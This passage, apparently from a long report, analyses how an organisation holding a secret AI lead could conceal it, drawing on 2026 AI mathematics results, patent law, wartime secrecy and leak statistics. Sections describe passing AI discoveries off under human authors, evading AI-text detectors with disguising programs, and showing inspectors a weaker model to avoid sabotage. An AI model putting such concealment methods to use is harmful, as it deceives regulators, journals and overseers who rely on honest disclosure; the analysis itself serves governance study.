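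In 2026, the company could give a better answer by saying that it uses AI like everyone else. It would then need to hide only how good its model is.

Each invention is believable on its own, because any one firm can have a brilliant team, but the total is harder to explain. If the world normally sees one invention of this importance a year, five or more would appear in the same year by chance about once in 270 years. In the story, people talk of a new golden age for science. In 2026 they would probably credit the public AI models that every laboratory can use.

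The common owner might stay hidden for some time. Since March 2025 American companies have not had to report their owners to the US Treasury, although Britain still publishes the names of people who control more than a quarter of a company. Banks would know more about the ownership than the public would. The drugs would be the hardest to pass off as human work, because regulators require years of trial results and manufacturing records before a firm can sell them.

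### Putting a person's name on a discovery

A holder that wants to publish one discovery under a human name needs someone to pose as its author. The safest choice is a specialist whose earlier work already points towards the result, who can defend it to other specialists and will keep the secret. An obscure author can work too, at least in mathematics. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had published very little, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other. Experts accepted the proof within weeks because they could check it themselves.

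The author then needs a history of the idea, including drafts, failed attempts and conversations with colleagues. Forging old documents is risky, since computers and mail servers record dates. It would be safer for the AI to break the proof into steps and let the author work through them over a year or two, giving talks and publishing weaker versions along the way. The notebooks would then be genuine, and misleading only about where the ideas came from. The engineers in Tegmark's story go through something similar without knowing it.

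One person can easily disguise how fast they work. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years secretly proving Fermat's Last Theorem. To keep colleagues from wondering what he was doing, he published a large piece of nearly finished work in small instalments, about one every six months.

An AI's advances may be too large to pass as human work. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function closely tied to the prime numbers, and holds that all the important points where it equals zero lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. The proven share was one-third in 1974, so people had added about 8 points in nearly half a century. At that rate, Claude's 25.6 points would have taken them about 140 years.

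A secretive holder could have published the 43% result under a professor's name and kept the rest for later. But an unpublished result can lose its value at any moment. The proof of the whole hypothesis made the 67.2% result obsolete three months after the August announcement.

Another option is to publish under a pen name. William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery, published a famous statistical test in 1908 as "Student" because the company didn't want its staff publishing under their own names. The inventor of Bitcoin, "Satoshi Nakamoto", has never had to give a lecture or show anyone a notebook. But a pen name encourages people to look for the person behind it, as they still do with Nakamoto.

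### What would give a false author away

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results cover most broad areas of mathematics and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. Of the results, 42% came with complete computer-checked proofs. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for frontier work.

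No human mathematician works in that many fields or that fast, so a holder that wanted to pass off the whole collection as human work would need hundreds of authors. If it recruited 372, and each had only a 1% chance of letting the secret out in a given year, the chance that all of them kept it for the year would be about 2%.

A proof's length can also reveal that AI produced it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. At ten pages a day, a person would need 68 years to write it. But many important AI proofs are no longer than human ones. OpenAI's partial result on the same hypothesis, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the region where they could have been, is 199 pages long, and its paper on whether any procedure can tell which equations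 have solutions in fractions is 62.

Experts may also notice that a result stops at a strange point. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined anybody proving OpenAI's partial result without also proving the full hypothesis. A human author would have had to explain how they got so far by a route that nobody else had thought worth trying.

A person who claims a major discovery will be questioned about it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who had done this would have won "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). The medal is the best-known prize in mathematics, and a winner spends years giving lectures, supervising students and answering questions about the work. An author who had only memorised the proof would probably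 be unable to answer the first unexpected question. One who had spent two years learning it might do as well as a real discoverer, except when asked for the next result, and the AI could help with that too.

A lack of notebooks is weaker evidence of hidden AI use than it seems, because some honest discoverers have none. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recalled working out one of the most important ideas in modern cryptography in about half an hour at home. He wrote nothing down because the rules did not allow notes on secret work outside the office.

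### What AI detectors can find

A paper's wording is the easiest thing to test, but it now reveals very little. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, August 2026) estimated how many open-access biomedical papers had help from a language model. It compared how often 379 words that such models favour appeared with how often the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted they would.

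The word "these", for example, appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, when the trend predicted 33%. Even if every abstract that AI had edited contained the word, AI must have edited at least

(0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 25%

of them. With many words at once and the full text of each paper, the estimate rose to 89%. It would be too high if people have started to copy the style of AI, and it describes the whole collection without showing which papers had help. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) warns against judging individual papers by such features, since they may reflect translation or light editing.

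AI wording in a paper is almost useless as evidence of a hidden lead when 89% of other papers also show it. Suppose papers based on a secret AI's discoveries would show it 95% of the time. An observer who thought there was a 5% chance that a paper came from such a discovery should raise that to only 5.3% after finding AI wording in it.

Commercial detectors judge individual texts, and some rarely mistake human writing for AI. Two of them made no mistakes on a sample of 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). They are less reliable when a person and an AI have written a text together. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that one leading detector wrongly flagged about ten times as many human essays when the researchers relaxed its confidence threshold and counted "mixed" verdicts as AI. In the study of American newspapers, two detectors gave different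 verdicts on 118 of 1,000 articles.

A secret model's writing is even harder to detect, because no detector has trained on it. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested a similar case in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, then trained detectors on text from a company's older models and tested them on text from its next one. They set thresholds that let the detectors wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts.

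In 18 of 20 cases, the detectors still caught more than 85% of the new model's rewrites. In the other two, they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two models differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors, so a hidden model's chance of escaping detection depends on how much its writing differs from that of earlier models.

Nakajima and Mizuno also gave detectors examples from all 23 models, including Muse-Glimmer, and tested the commercial detector Pangram:

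| Screening method | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 separate detectors, any of which can raise the alarm | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on all 23 models | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram | 0.02% | Most |

A journal that sets its detector to catch nearly all AI-written text will falsely accuse one honest author in eight, and reducing false accusations to almost none means missing a lot of that text. Some venues already act on detector results. In 2026, a leading computer science conference used a commercial detector to reject 178 submissions to one of its tracks without review, 18.4% of the total.

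A careful holder could avoid being flagged by checking a paper with the same commercial detectors before submitting it, or by running it through a program that disguises AI writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), most of the high scores that the detector Pangram gave AI text disappeared after the text went through such a program. The named author could also write the paper, because a detector judges the wording and can't show who had the idea.

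### GCHQ and DES

James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon after. GCHQ saw little use for the work at the time and kept it secret.

American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, became famous and founded an industry on them. GCHQ disclosed its earlier work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The unused discovery had left no trace for more than twenty years, but GCHQ had lost the credit and the head start. A holder that withholds an AI's discoveries while it invents a believable history for them runs the same risk, and rivals with their own AI would probably make the same discoveries in much less than the six years it took the academics to match Ellis.

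DES, the American cipher that IBM had secretly strengthened against an unpublished attack, is closer to the Omega Team's inventions because its makers put it on sale. Anyone could read the whole design, including eight tables of numbers that IBM had chosen to defeat the attack. Outsiders noticed that the numbers weren't random and that nobody would explain them, and they suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in the cipher. In 1978 a US Senate committee investigated and cleared the agency of tampering.

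The critics had found a real trace but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, which protected the secret but damaged the product's reputation. Anyone could still examine the trace later. Once the attack was public, academics found that replacing the tables with random ones made the cipher much weaker. A drug or computer chip designed by a secret AI might contain similar choices that its supposed inventors couldn't justify, and buyers could study them for decades.

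### Inventors, authors and the law

Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. To be an inventor under American law, a person must conceive the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their mind.

In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its guidance on AI. The 2024 version required a person to have made a significant contribution to the invention, under a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention. The joint-inventor test now matters only when several people worked together.

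This helps a company whose scientists use AI heavily, but not one whose AI did everything. If Prometheus designed the complete battery and an engineer only read the report, no human conceived it, and an application that names the engineer as the inventor is false. The patent office probably wouldn't find out, since it generally accepts the names it receives.

The danger comes later, if the patent becomes valuable enough to litigate. A competitor that the owner sues can demand documents and question the inventor under oath about how the idea arose. If the court finds that no human conceived the invention, the patent is invalid, and the owner cannot save it by naming a different inventor. If the court finds that the owner meant to deceive the patent office, it can refuse to enforce any part of the patent. In the US, inventors also sign a declaration acknowledging that a deliberate false statement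 can be punished by a fine or up to five years in prison.

Any competitor can learn how to make a product from its patent. The holder of a secret lead would often do better to keep the method as a trade secret, which needs no named inventor, but that works only if buyers can't work out the method by taking the product apart. A battery would be hard to protect this way, and an improved manufacturing process would be easier.

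The Omegas' media company would face a similar choice. In March 2025 an American appeals court confirmed that only works with a human author can be copyrighted. If the company admitted that its AI had made a film alone, anyone could legally copy it. If it registered the film under a person's name, it would risk losing the registration and being fined up to $2,500 for the false statement, a trivial sum for a company earning $100 million a day.

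Investors have stronger protection. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors by claiming that AI did work that people in the Philippines were doing by hand. A firm that raised money by claiming to employ a team of scientists that did not exist could face the same charge.

Scientific papers involve less legal risk. Journals generally refuse to list AI as an author and ask people to disclose their use of it, but the usual penalty for hiding it is rejection or retraction. The legal risk grows if someone who falsely claims authorship accepts a prize or a grant.

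### Credit for the proofs of 2026

In practice, the leading developers advertised what their AI had done. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, credited Claude from the start and published millions of lines of computer-checkable code. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". The institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, added that people still had to rigorously understand the proof.

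Openness did not prevent an argument over credit. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and set a new unreleased model to work on the rest. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what followed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a smoothly moving fluid could ever reach infinite speed under them.

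About 100 agents first solved an easier version of the problem that ignores the fluid's internal friction. OpenAI then concentrated its agents on the full problem and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, proved after 88 hours that a smooth outside force can make a fluid that starts at rest reach infinite speed in a finite time. A computer-checked version of the proof took another 17 hours.

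The rumour had come from the work of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had used AI to solve a related problem, also with an outside force, and published the solution about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement on 8 September, as Quanta Magazine noted. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned of their approach, and whether private material they had typed into Codex had played a part. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

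OpenAI denied using Buckmaster and Alpöge's work and acknowledged that they had been first on the related problem. It said it had accessed no specific user data, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the OpenAI proof used an approach similar to theirs, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed. OpenAI said the proofs differed significantly.

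The dispute is partly encouraging for a holder that wants to use a false author, because nobody could establish from the proof alone where its ideas had come from, although OpenAI had published it and offered to show its prompts to Buckmaster and Alpöge. But news of a project by two people had reached a competitor before they published anything, and within hours of the announcement mathematicians were comparing dates, methods and private messages. A false author would face the same questions from rivals with genuine records.

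A lab could even use the prize rules to find a suitable author. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the Clay institute's rule that an award may include someone whose earlier work was crucial to the solution, and imagines the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the institute can't give it to an AI. If OpenAI had wanted secrecy and either of them had agreed to help, a proof in his name would have looked like the natural end of his research.

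OpenAI had little reason to present its proof as human work. It spent millions of dollars on the proof, declined to claim the prize and presented the result as evidence of how quickly its systems were improving. A theorem brings its author fame but very little money, so the holder of a secret lead who wanted to avoid attention would rarely gain by publishing one. The holder would do better to use its AI to make modest products in a field where many companies already use AI, and to keep secret any mathematics that breaks ciphers.

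## First use in war

An army that suffers an unexpected defeat has to find the cause, because it may suffer another one the next day. Its commanders can question survivors, collect wreckage and put their best engineers to work on the problem. Someone who buys a suspiciously good battery can use it without asking who designed it.

### What a battle leaves behind

Some weapons fail and often land intact near the enemy. The others leave fragments, craters and witnesses. Radars, satellites and radio receivers also make recordings that analysts can study for years.

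A weapon that transmits gives the enemy a signal to follow, though the enemy cannot always act on it. In the summer of 1943, British night fighters carried a device that picked up the radar of German fighters from eighty miles away or more. The device made about 1,180 contacts in under three months but led to only twenty fights, largely because the British aircraft were too slow.

Unexplained losses are more ambiguous evidence than wreckage, as the German inquiries into Enigma showed. An enemy can learn from wreckage both that it has missed something and how to copy it. The Allies held back two inventions because they feared this.

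### Window

By 1942 both Britain and Germany used radar to direct their night fighters and anti-aircraft guns. Window was the British codename for strips of foil that a bomber could drop in bundles. The foil produced an echo like an aircraft's on a radar screen, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*.

The British Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. They changed their minds when Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would also confuse the radar inside night fighters. Germany could easily copy it and blind Britain's own defences.

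The secret was already leaking. Airmen gossiped about Window, and it inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed. By October British intelligence was certain, correctly, that the Germans understood the principle. According to the RAF Museum, Germany had considered the same idea and dropped it for fear that Britain, which already knew of it, would copy it.

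Britain lost many bombers by delaying its use of Window. Between 1 April and 14 July 1943, it lost 858 bombers and Germany lost 27. Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, estimated that using Window in those months might have saved Britain 230 bombers and Germany 16. His estimate was optimistic because it assumed that fighters and guns with jammed radar would hit nothing. But even if Window had been half as effective as he assumed, Britain would have gained far more than Germany.

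Churchill finally took responsibility for the decision on 15 July, and the bombers first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of the 24th. British listeners heard German controllers and pilots in confusion on the radio, and bomber crews saw searchlights sweeping the sky aimlessly. The effect faded quickly:

| Night in 1943 | Target | Bombers sent | Bombers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Hamburg | 791 | 12 (1.5%) |
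| 27 July | Hamburg | 787 | 17 (2.2%) |
| 29 July | Hamburg | 777 | 30 (3.9%) |
| 2 August | Hamburg | 740 | 30 (4.1%) |
| 31 August | Berlin | 622 | 47 (7.6%) |

German controllers had been guiding each fighter to a particular bomber, but they could not do this when their screens were full of false echoes. By the second Hamburg raid they were instead broadcasting the course and height of the whole formation and leaving pilots to find the bombers by eye. They also made more use of Wild Boar, a tactic they had begun trying before Window appeared. Fighters hunted over the burning target, where the fires made the bombers visible. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a German radar operator whose crew shot down two bombers this way over Berlin: "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night". On 31 August German aircraft also dropped white flares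 from above.

The table exaggerates the German recovery, because Berlin was a longer and more dangerous flight than Hamburg and thunderstorms disrupted the raid of 2 August. In 33 major raids on Germany between late July and mid-November, Britain lost an average of 4.1% of its bombers, compared with 4.7% in that spring's campaign against the Ruhr, when many flights were shorter. Window therefore kept some value, but within a week it no longer gave the near-immunity of the first night. Germany made little effective use of its own foil.

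By the threshold formula, Britain should have acted much sooner. Once the Germans knew the principle, waiting protected almost nothing.

### The proximity fuze

An ordinary anti-aircraft shell exploded when a timer set by the gunners ran out, whether or not it was near the aircraft. The proximity fuze contained a small radio that transmitted in flight and detonated the shell when the echo from a target was strong enough. For a 5-inch naval shell, this happened within about 70 yards. In a shipboard trial in August 1942, four bursts destroyed all three target planes on the first morning (Howeth, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, 1963).

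American ships first used the proximity fuze in combat in January 1943. That year they fired about 9,100 5-inch anti-aircraft shells with proximity fuzes and 27,200 with time fuzes, and the Navy credited the proximity fuze with 51% of the hits. Per shell, it was about three times as effective as the time fuze.

The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the British and American war effort, banned the fuze wherever the enemy might recover one. Ships could fire it over deep water, where a dud would sink. The danger was real, because the British had recovered a German magnetic mine and worked out how it functioned, according to WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*, a page on a history site. A German copy of the fuze would have been a disaster for the Allies, who had far more bombers in the air than Germany did. Even the phrase "proximity fuze" was secret, so people called it the VT fuze, according to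 Kolakowski's *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History*.

Duds were common. In one early test, 30% of the fuzes failed to go off. At that rate, ten shells fired over land would have a 97% chance of including at least one dud. The designers had added a self-destruct device, but an army firing thousands of shells could not expect it to work every time.

In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London, and the Chiefs reluctantly allowed gunners to use the fuze against them. Most of the guns moved to the Channel coast, where they could still fire over water. The defenders destroyed 24% of the V-1s they engaged in the first week and 79% in the last month of the eighty-day attack. The fuze was probably not the only reason for the improvement, because the gunners also had better radar and better positions by then. When Germany turned its V-1s on Antwerp that autumn,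 the Chiefs lifted the remaining restrictions. American artillery began using the fuze against troops in the Ardennes in December.

Accounts of the fuze's effect in the Ardennes differ widely. Kolakowski quotes General Patton's opinion that it won the battle, and Howeth calls the results devastating. The US Army's official history, reproduced in the Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, says that gunners used the fuze on only a few occasions before the Allied counterattack in January, and calls the claims that it stopped the German advance "grossly exaggerated". The Army's account is more convincing because it traces which battalions had the ammunition and whether they fired it.

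The war in Europe ended a few months later, so Germany had little time to find a defence, though finding one may not have been difficult. In *Proximity Fuze Jamming*, Salisbury recalls that officials secretly asked him to try to build a jammer because they doubted the chief developer's assurance that nobody could interfere with the fuze. WW2DB reports that the fuze turned out to be easy to defeat. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, kept this from the armed forces because he thought they would never use the fuze if they knew.

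### How long a surprise lasts

Russia's response to a guided shell in Ukraine shows how quickly a modern army can adapt. Excalibur is an American artillery shell guided to its target by satellite signals. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a committee of the US Congress that Excalibur had hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. That May, *The Washington Post* described confidential Ukrainian assessments that also put the rate below 10% but showed it falling over several months.

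On Patt's figures, the success rate halved about every twelve days. If it kept falling at that pace, an army that fired the same number of shells every day would never get more total hits than seventeen days of firing at the opening success rate would give. It should therefore save up a large stock and fire most of it in the first two weeks.

American forces had used Excalibur openly for about fifteen years, and Russia already had powerful jammers. A weapon based on an unfamiliar principle might stay effective for longer. But an enemy may be unprepared even for a weapon it understands. Germany knew the principle of Window and still lost control of its night defences for a few days.

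Unlike the developers of Window, the holder of an AI lead may be able to respond to an enemy countermeasure by having the AI design a new weapon, or a new version of the old one, before the enemy has finished adapting. Losing the surprise of the first weapon would then matter much less. But a new weapon every few weeks would look suspicious, as the Omega Team's many inventions would.

### Captured weapons and invisible planning

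An enemy that captures a weapon can usually learn how it works but not who designed it. If a drone has an unusually efficient motor, the enemy's engineers can measure and copy it, but they would probably credit a talented human team.

Software is more revealing. If a drone carries an AI that chooses its own route and targets, the enemy may be able to extract the model from a crashed drone and test what it can do. A careful holder of the lead would keep its best model at home and put a weaker one in the drone, which would then perform worse, especially where jamming cut it off from headquarters.

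AI that improves planning, targeting or timing leaves much less evidence, because it can work with ordinary weapons. If a missile hits a hidden headquarters after another of the same type missed one a month earlier, examining the fragments won't explain the improvement. The enemy can observe only that its opponent has become better at finding targets.

How soon the enemy notices depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose an army strikes places where the enemy may have hidden a headquarters, and ordinary intelligence is right one time in five. If AI raises that to half the time, the army's record will typically be three standard deviations above the old average after 16 strikes. If AI raises it to one time in four, this takes about 580 strikes. The war might end first, and the army's ordinary intelligence might improve in the meantime.

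Like the supplier in the negotiation example, the enemy would probably look first for a more familiar cause, such as spies, broken ciphers or careless soldiers with mobile phones. It could test some of these explanations, for example by turning off its radios for a week to see whether the accurate strikes continued. If the AI combined many weak clues, the strikes might continue almost unchanged, and the enemy would wrongly conclude that its radios had given nothing away.

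If the search led the enemy to change its ciphers and ban phones, the holder could still lose much of the information that its AI used. The holder could also fly reconnaissance over a target before striking it, as the Allies did to protect Ultra, which could help give the enemy another explanation for the best strikes.

### AI in the operations of 2026

Much of what the public learned about AI in the American operations of 2026 came from journalists and officials. In January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that they had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation, through the data company Palantir. Anthropic and the Pentagon were then arguing over what limits the company could place on military use of its models. The dispute gave reporters a reason to ask about the raid and people on both sides a reason to talk.

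At the end of February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American newspapers soon reported that commanders were using Claude to assess intelligence and help select targets. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, confirmed that his forces were using several AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and said that people made the final decisions about what to strike.

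Iran could not have learned from missile fragments that the American military had used AI. The military said it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day. AI could explain that unusually fast pace, but so could months of preparation and a large number of aircraft. The disclosures showed that the military used AI, but not how much it had helped. A state with a far better secret model could have truthfully made the same public statements.

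### When a state should show its strength

A state may want its enemies to know about its lead, because an advantage they have never heard of cannot deter them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but fails to tell anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* is mainly about capabilities that stop working when the enemy learns about them. A new tank remains useful after its unveiling, but a state that learns someone has found a flaw in its missile software can fix the flaw.

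In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret so that the Soviet Union would not make them quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed it, and the Americans took years to regain part of the ability.

Announcing a lead without proving it may not achieve much. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a government has a hidden lead, and that the government would announce a lead 50% of the time if it had one and 30% of the time if it didn't. An announcement should then raise the rival's estimate to only about 16%. Proof would be more persuasive but might also show the rival how to defend itself.

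In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) argue that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a secret capability when two conditions hold. First, others could duplicate it, so the advantage will disappear anyway and the state may as well gain something from it first. Second, the enemy may not be able to counter it, so the state loses little by revealing it.

Their earlier examples fit this pattern. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio conversations to prove that Moscow was lying. Other countries could intercept such conversations too, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures. By contrast, the United States said nothing about an alleged programme called Canopy Wing, which was meant to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear weapons.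 The Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses that the programme targeted fairly easily.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, feeding Soviet intelligence misleading technical details while letting it learn that the aircraft were real. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also objects to treating the choice between revealing and concealing as all or nothing. He warns that a weapon kept completely secret may fail in battle because nobody has practised with it. Even players in classified war games may know little about a secret weapon, which one of them called "magic pixie dust".

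Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state should consider how quickly it could take the next step after its rival responds. A state with an AI lead would therefore have more reason to disclose a capability if its AI could soon produce a better one. Mahnken also suggests hinting at weapons that may not exist, so that rivals waste money preparing for them. A state that did this often would find it harder to be believed when it told the truth.

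David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to Green and Long in *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) by raising the risk of technological diffusion. A state that shows its strength may help other countries to acquire the same weapon as well as to defend against it. Green and Long replied in the same exchange, and their theory already partly addresses this risk, since it favours disclosure where others could copy the capability anyway.

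That answer is weaker when there are many possible imitators. The main rival may have been about to build the weapon anyway, but a poorer state would not have tried without evidence that it could work. In AI, such evidence could be very valuable to a competitor. A developer that learns someone has built a much better model with an ordinary number of chips knows that a better method exists and can set its own researchers to finding it.

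Green and Long's conditions suggest different policies for different kinds of AI lead. A state that could read its enemy's ciphers should keep this secret, because the enemy would replace them if it found out. A state whose AI made its armed forces much better at planning might benefit from showing this in an exercise, because rivals could not easily counter better planning. But showing it would also give rivals a reason to attack the AI.

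### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would try to sabotage any state that seemed close to dominating the others through AI. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

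According to this argument, a state that builds an AI vastly better than people at nearly everything may have other states at its mercy if it keeps control of the AI, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project early. They might first covertly interfere with the model's training and, if that failed, physically attack the data centres. A state that expects this response should not try to dominate in the first place.

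Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they propose that states tell each other clearly which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

However, rivals can sabotage only the projects they know about. A state with a large lead that expects an attack if anyone finds out has a strong reason to hide the lead or understate it. It would also have reason to resist inspections or show inspectors a weaker model. The threat of sabotage, which is meant to discourage secret bids for dominance, could therefore encourage a state that has already begun one to hide it better.

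The main objection to MAIM is that rivals may not be able to tell when to act. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a state can retaliate after it detects an attack. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before the harm occurs, based on evidence about what computers are doing inside a rival's buildings. OpenAI's transfer of chips between projects in August 2026 would have been nearly invisible from outside. Even METR needed eleven weeks and Anthropic's cooperation to estimate a speed-up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less access and might have less time.

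Uncertainty could also lead a rival to attack projects that have no hidden lead. Suppose sabotage would certainly stop a project, and would harm the rival one-fifteenth as much as it expects the other state's dominance would. The rival should attack if the chance of that dominance exceeds about 7%. The electricity purchase in the earlier example left about a 10% chance of a hidden lead. If such a lead would bring dominance, that would be reason enough to attack, even though there would be about a 90% chance that no lead existed.

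A physical strike on a data centre could also start a war. Quieter sabotage is less likely to do so, but the victim might repair the damage in weeks or continue the work elsewhere with a copy of the model.

MAIM could still restrain a project that needed hundreds of thousands of new chips, since rivals would probably notice them in time. It would be much less effective against a state that had found a better training method and was using it in existing data centres.

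## Leaks, spies, incidents and legal disclosure

A rival can learn of a hidden lead from someone inside the project, without having to infer it from chip orders or suspiciously accurate missiles. Many people expect a secret superhuman AI to be exposed this way. The two great Allied secrets of the Second World War partly support this expectation, since insiders betrayed both, but only to the Soviet Union.

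### What Moscow knew

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Most had no idea what they were making, but Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, knew almost everything. He had been passing papers to Soviet intelligence since 1941, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, six weeks before the first test. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had approached the Soviets on his own initiative in October 1944, around his nineteenth birthday. Neither man knew about the other, so Moscow could check their reports against each other.

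The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American one, in August 1949. A month earlier, the CIA had estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953.

The Soviet Union learned of Allied work on an atomic bomb years before the public did. By the autumn of 1941, a Soviet agent in London had reported British plans for a bomb. The following spring, the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign of secret work. The public learned of the bomb only in August 1945, when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

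*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding, yet Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. The group expects China to find out about a secret American AI project in the same way, whether or not the American public does.

John Cairncross, a British civil servant, worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and smuggled decrypted German messages to his Soviet contact. Some of them helped the Soviet air force before the battle of Kursk. The Soviet Union had no reason to announce what it knew, because announcing it would have led Germany to change its ciphers and Britain to look for the spy. The wider public did not hear about Ultra, the Allied intelligence from such decrypts, until the 1970s.

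A holder whose rival has a spy in the project may therefore see no headlines and wrongly conclude that nobody knows.

### How long a secret lasts

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, worked out how long a group of people could keep a secret. Grimes, a physicist, was testing claims such as a faked Moon landing, but the formula applies to any group:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), with φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

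where:

- L is the probability that the secret has come out after t years;
- N is the number of people who know it;
- p is the probability that any one of them gives it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident;
- φ is the probability that at least one of them does so in a given year.

The formula assumes that one leak is enough, that people leak independently of one another, and that no outsider is investigating.

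To estimate p, Grimes took three real scandals and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out. Setting L to one half gives φ = ln 2 ÷ t, and so

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 ÷ t)^(1/N)

| Secret | People who may have known | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
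| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are very rough. For the NSA case, Grimes counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 to make the conspirators look as discreet as possible. If only 3,000 knew about the programme, the leak rate would be ten times higher. The FBI rate depends on when the secret is taken to have begun. It is 245 per million counting from the first internal complaints in 1992, and 21 per million counting from the founding of the laboratory in 1932.

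Grimes also estimated each rate from a single event. If a secret came out after six years, the yearly chance of exposure could plausibly have been anything from about a thirteenth of Grimes's estimate to four times it. And the sample contains only secrets that came out, which makes people look more likely to talk than they are.

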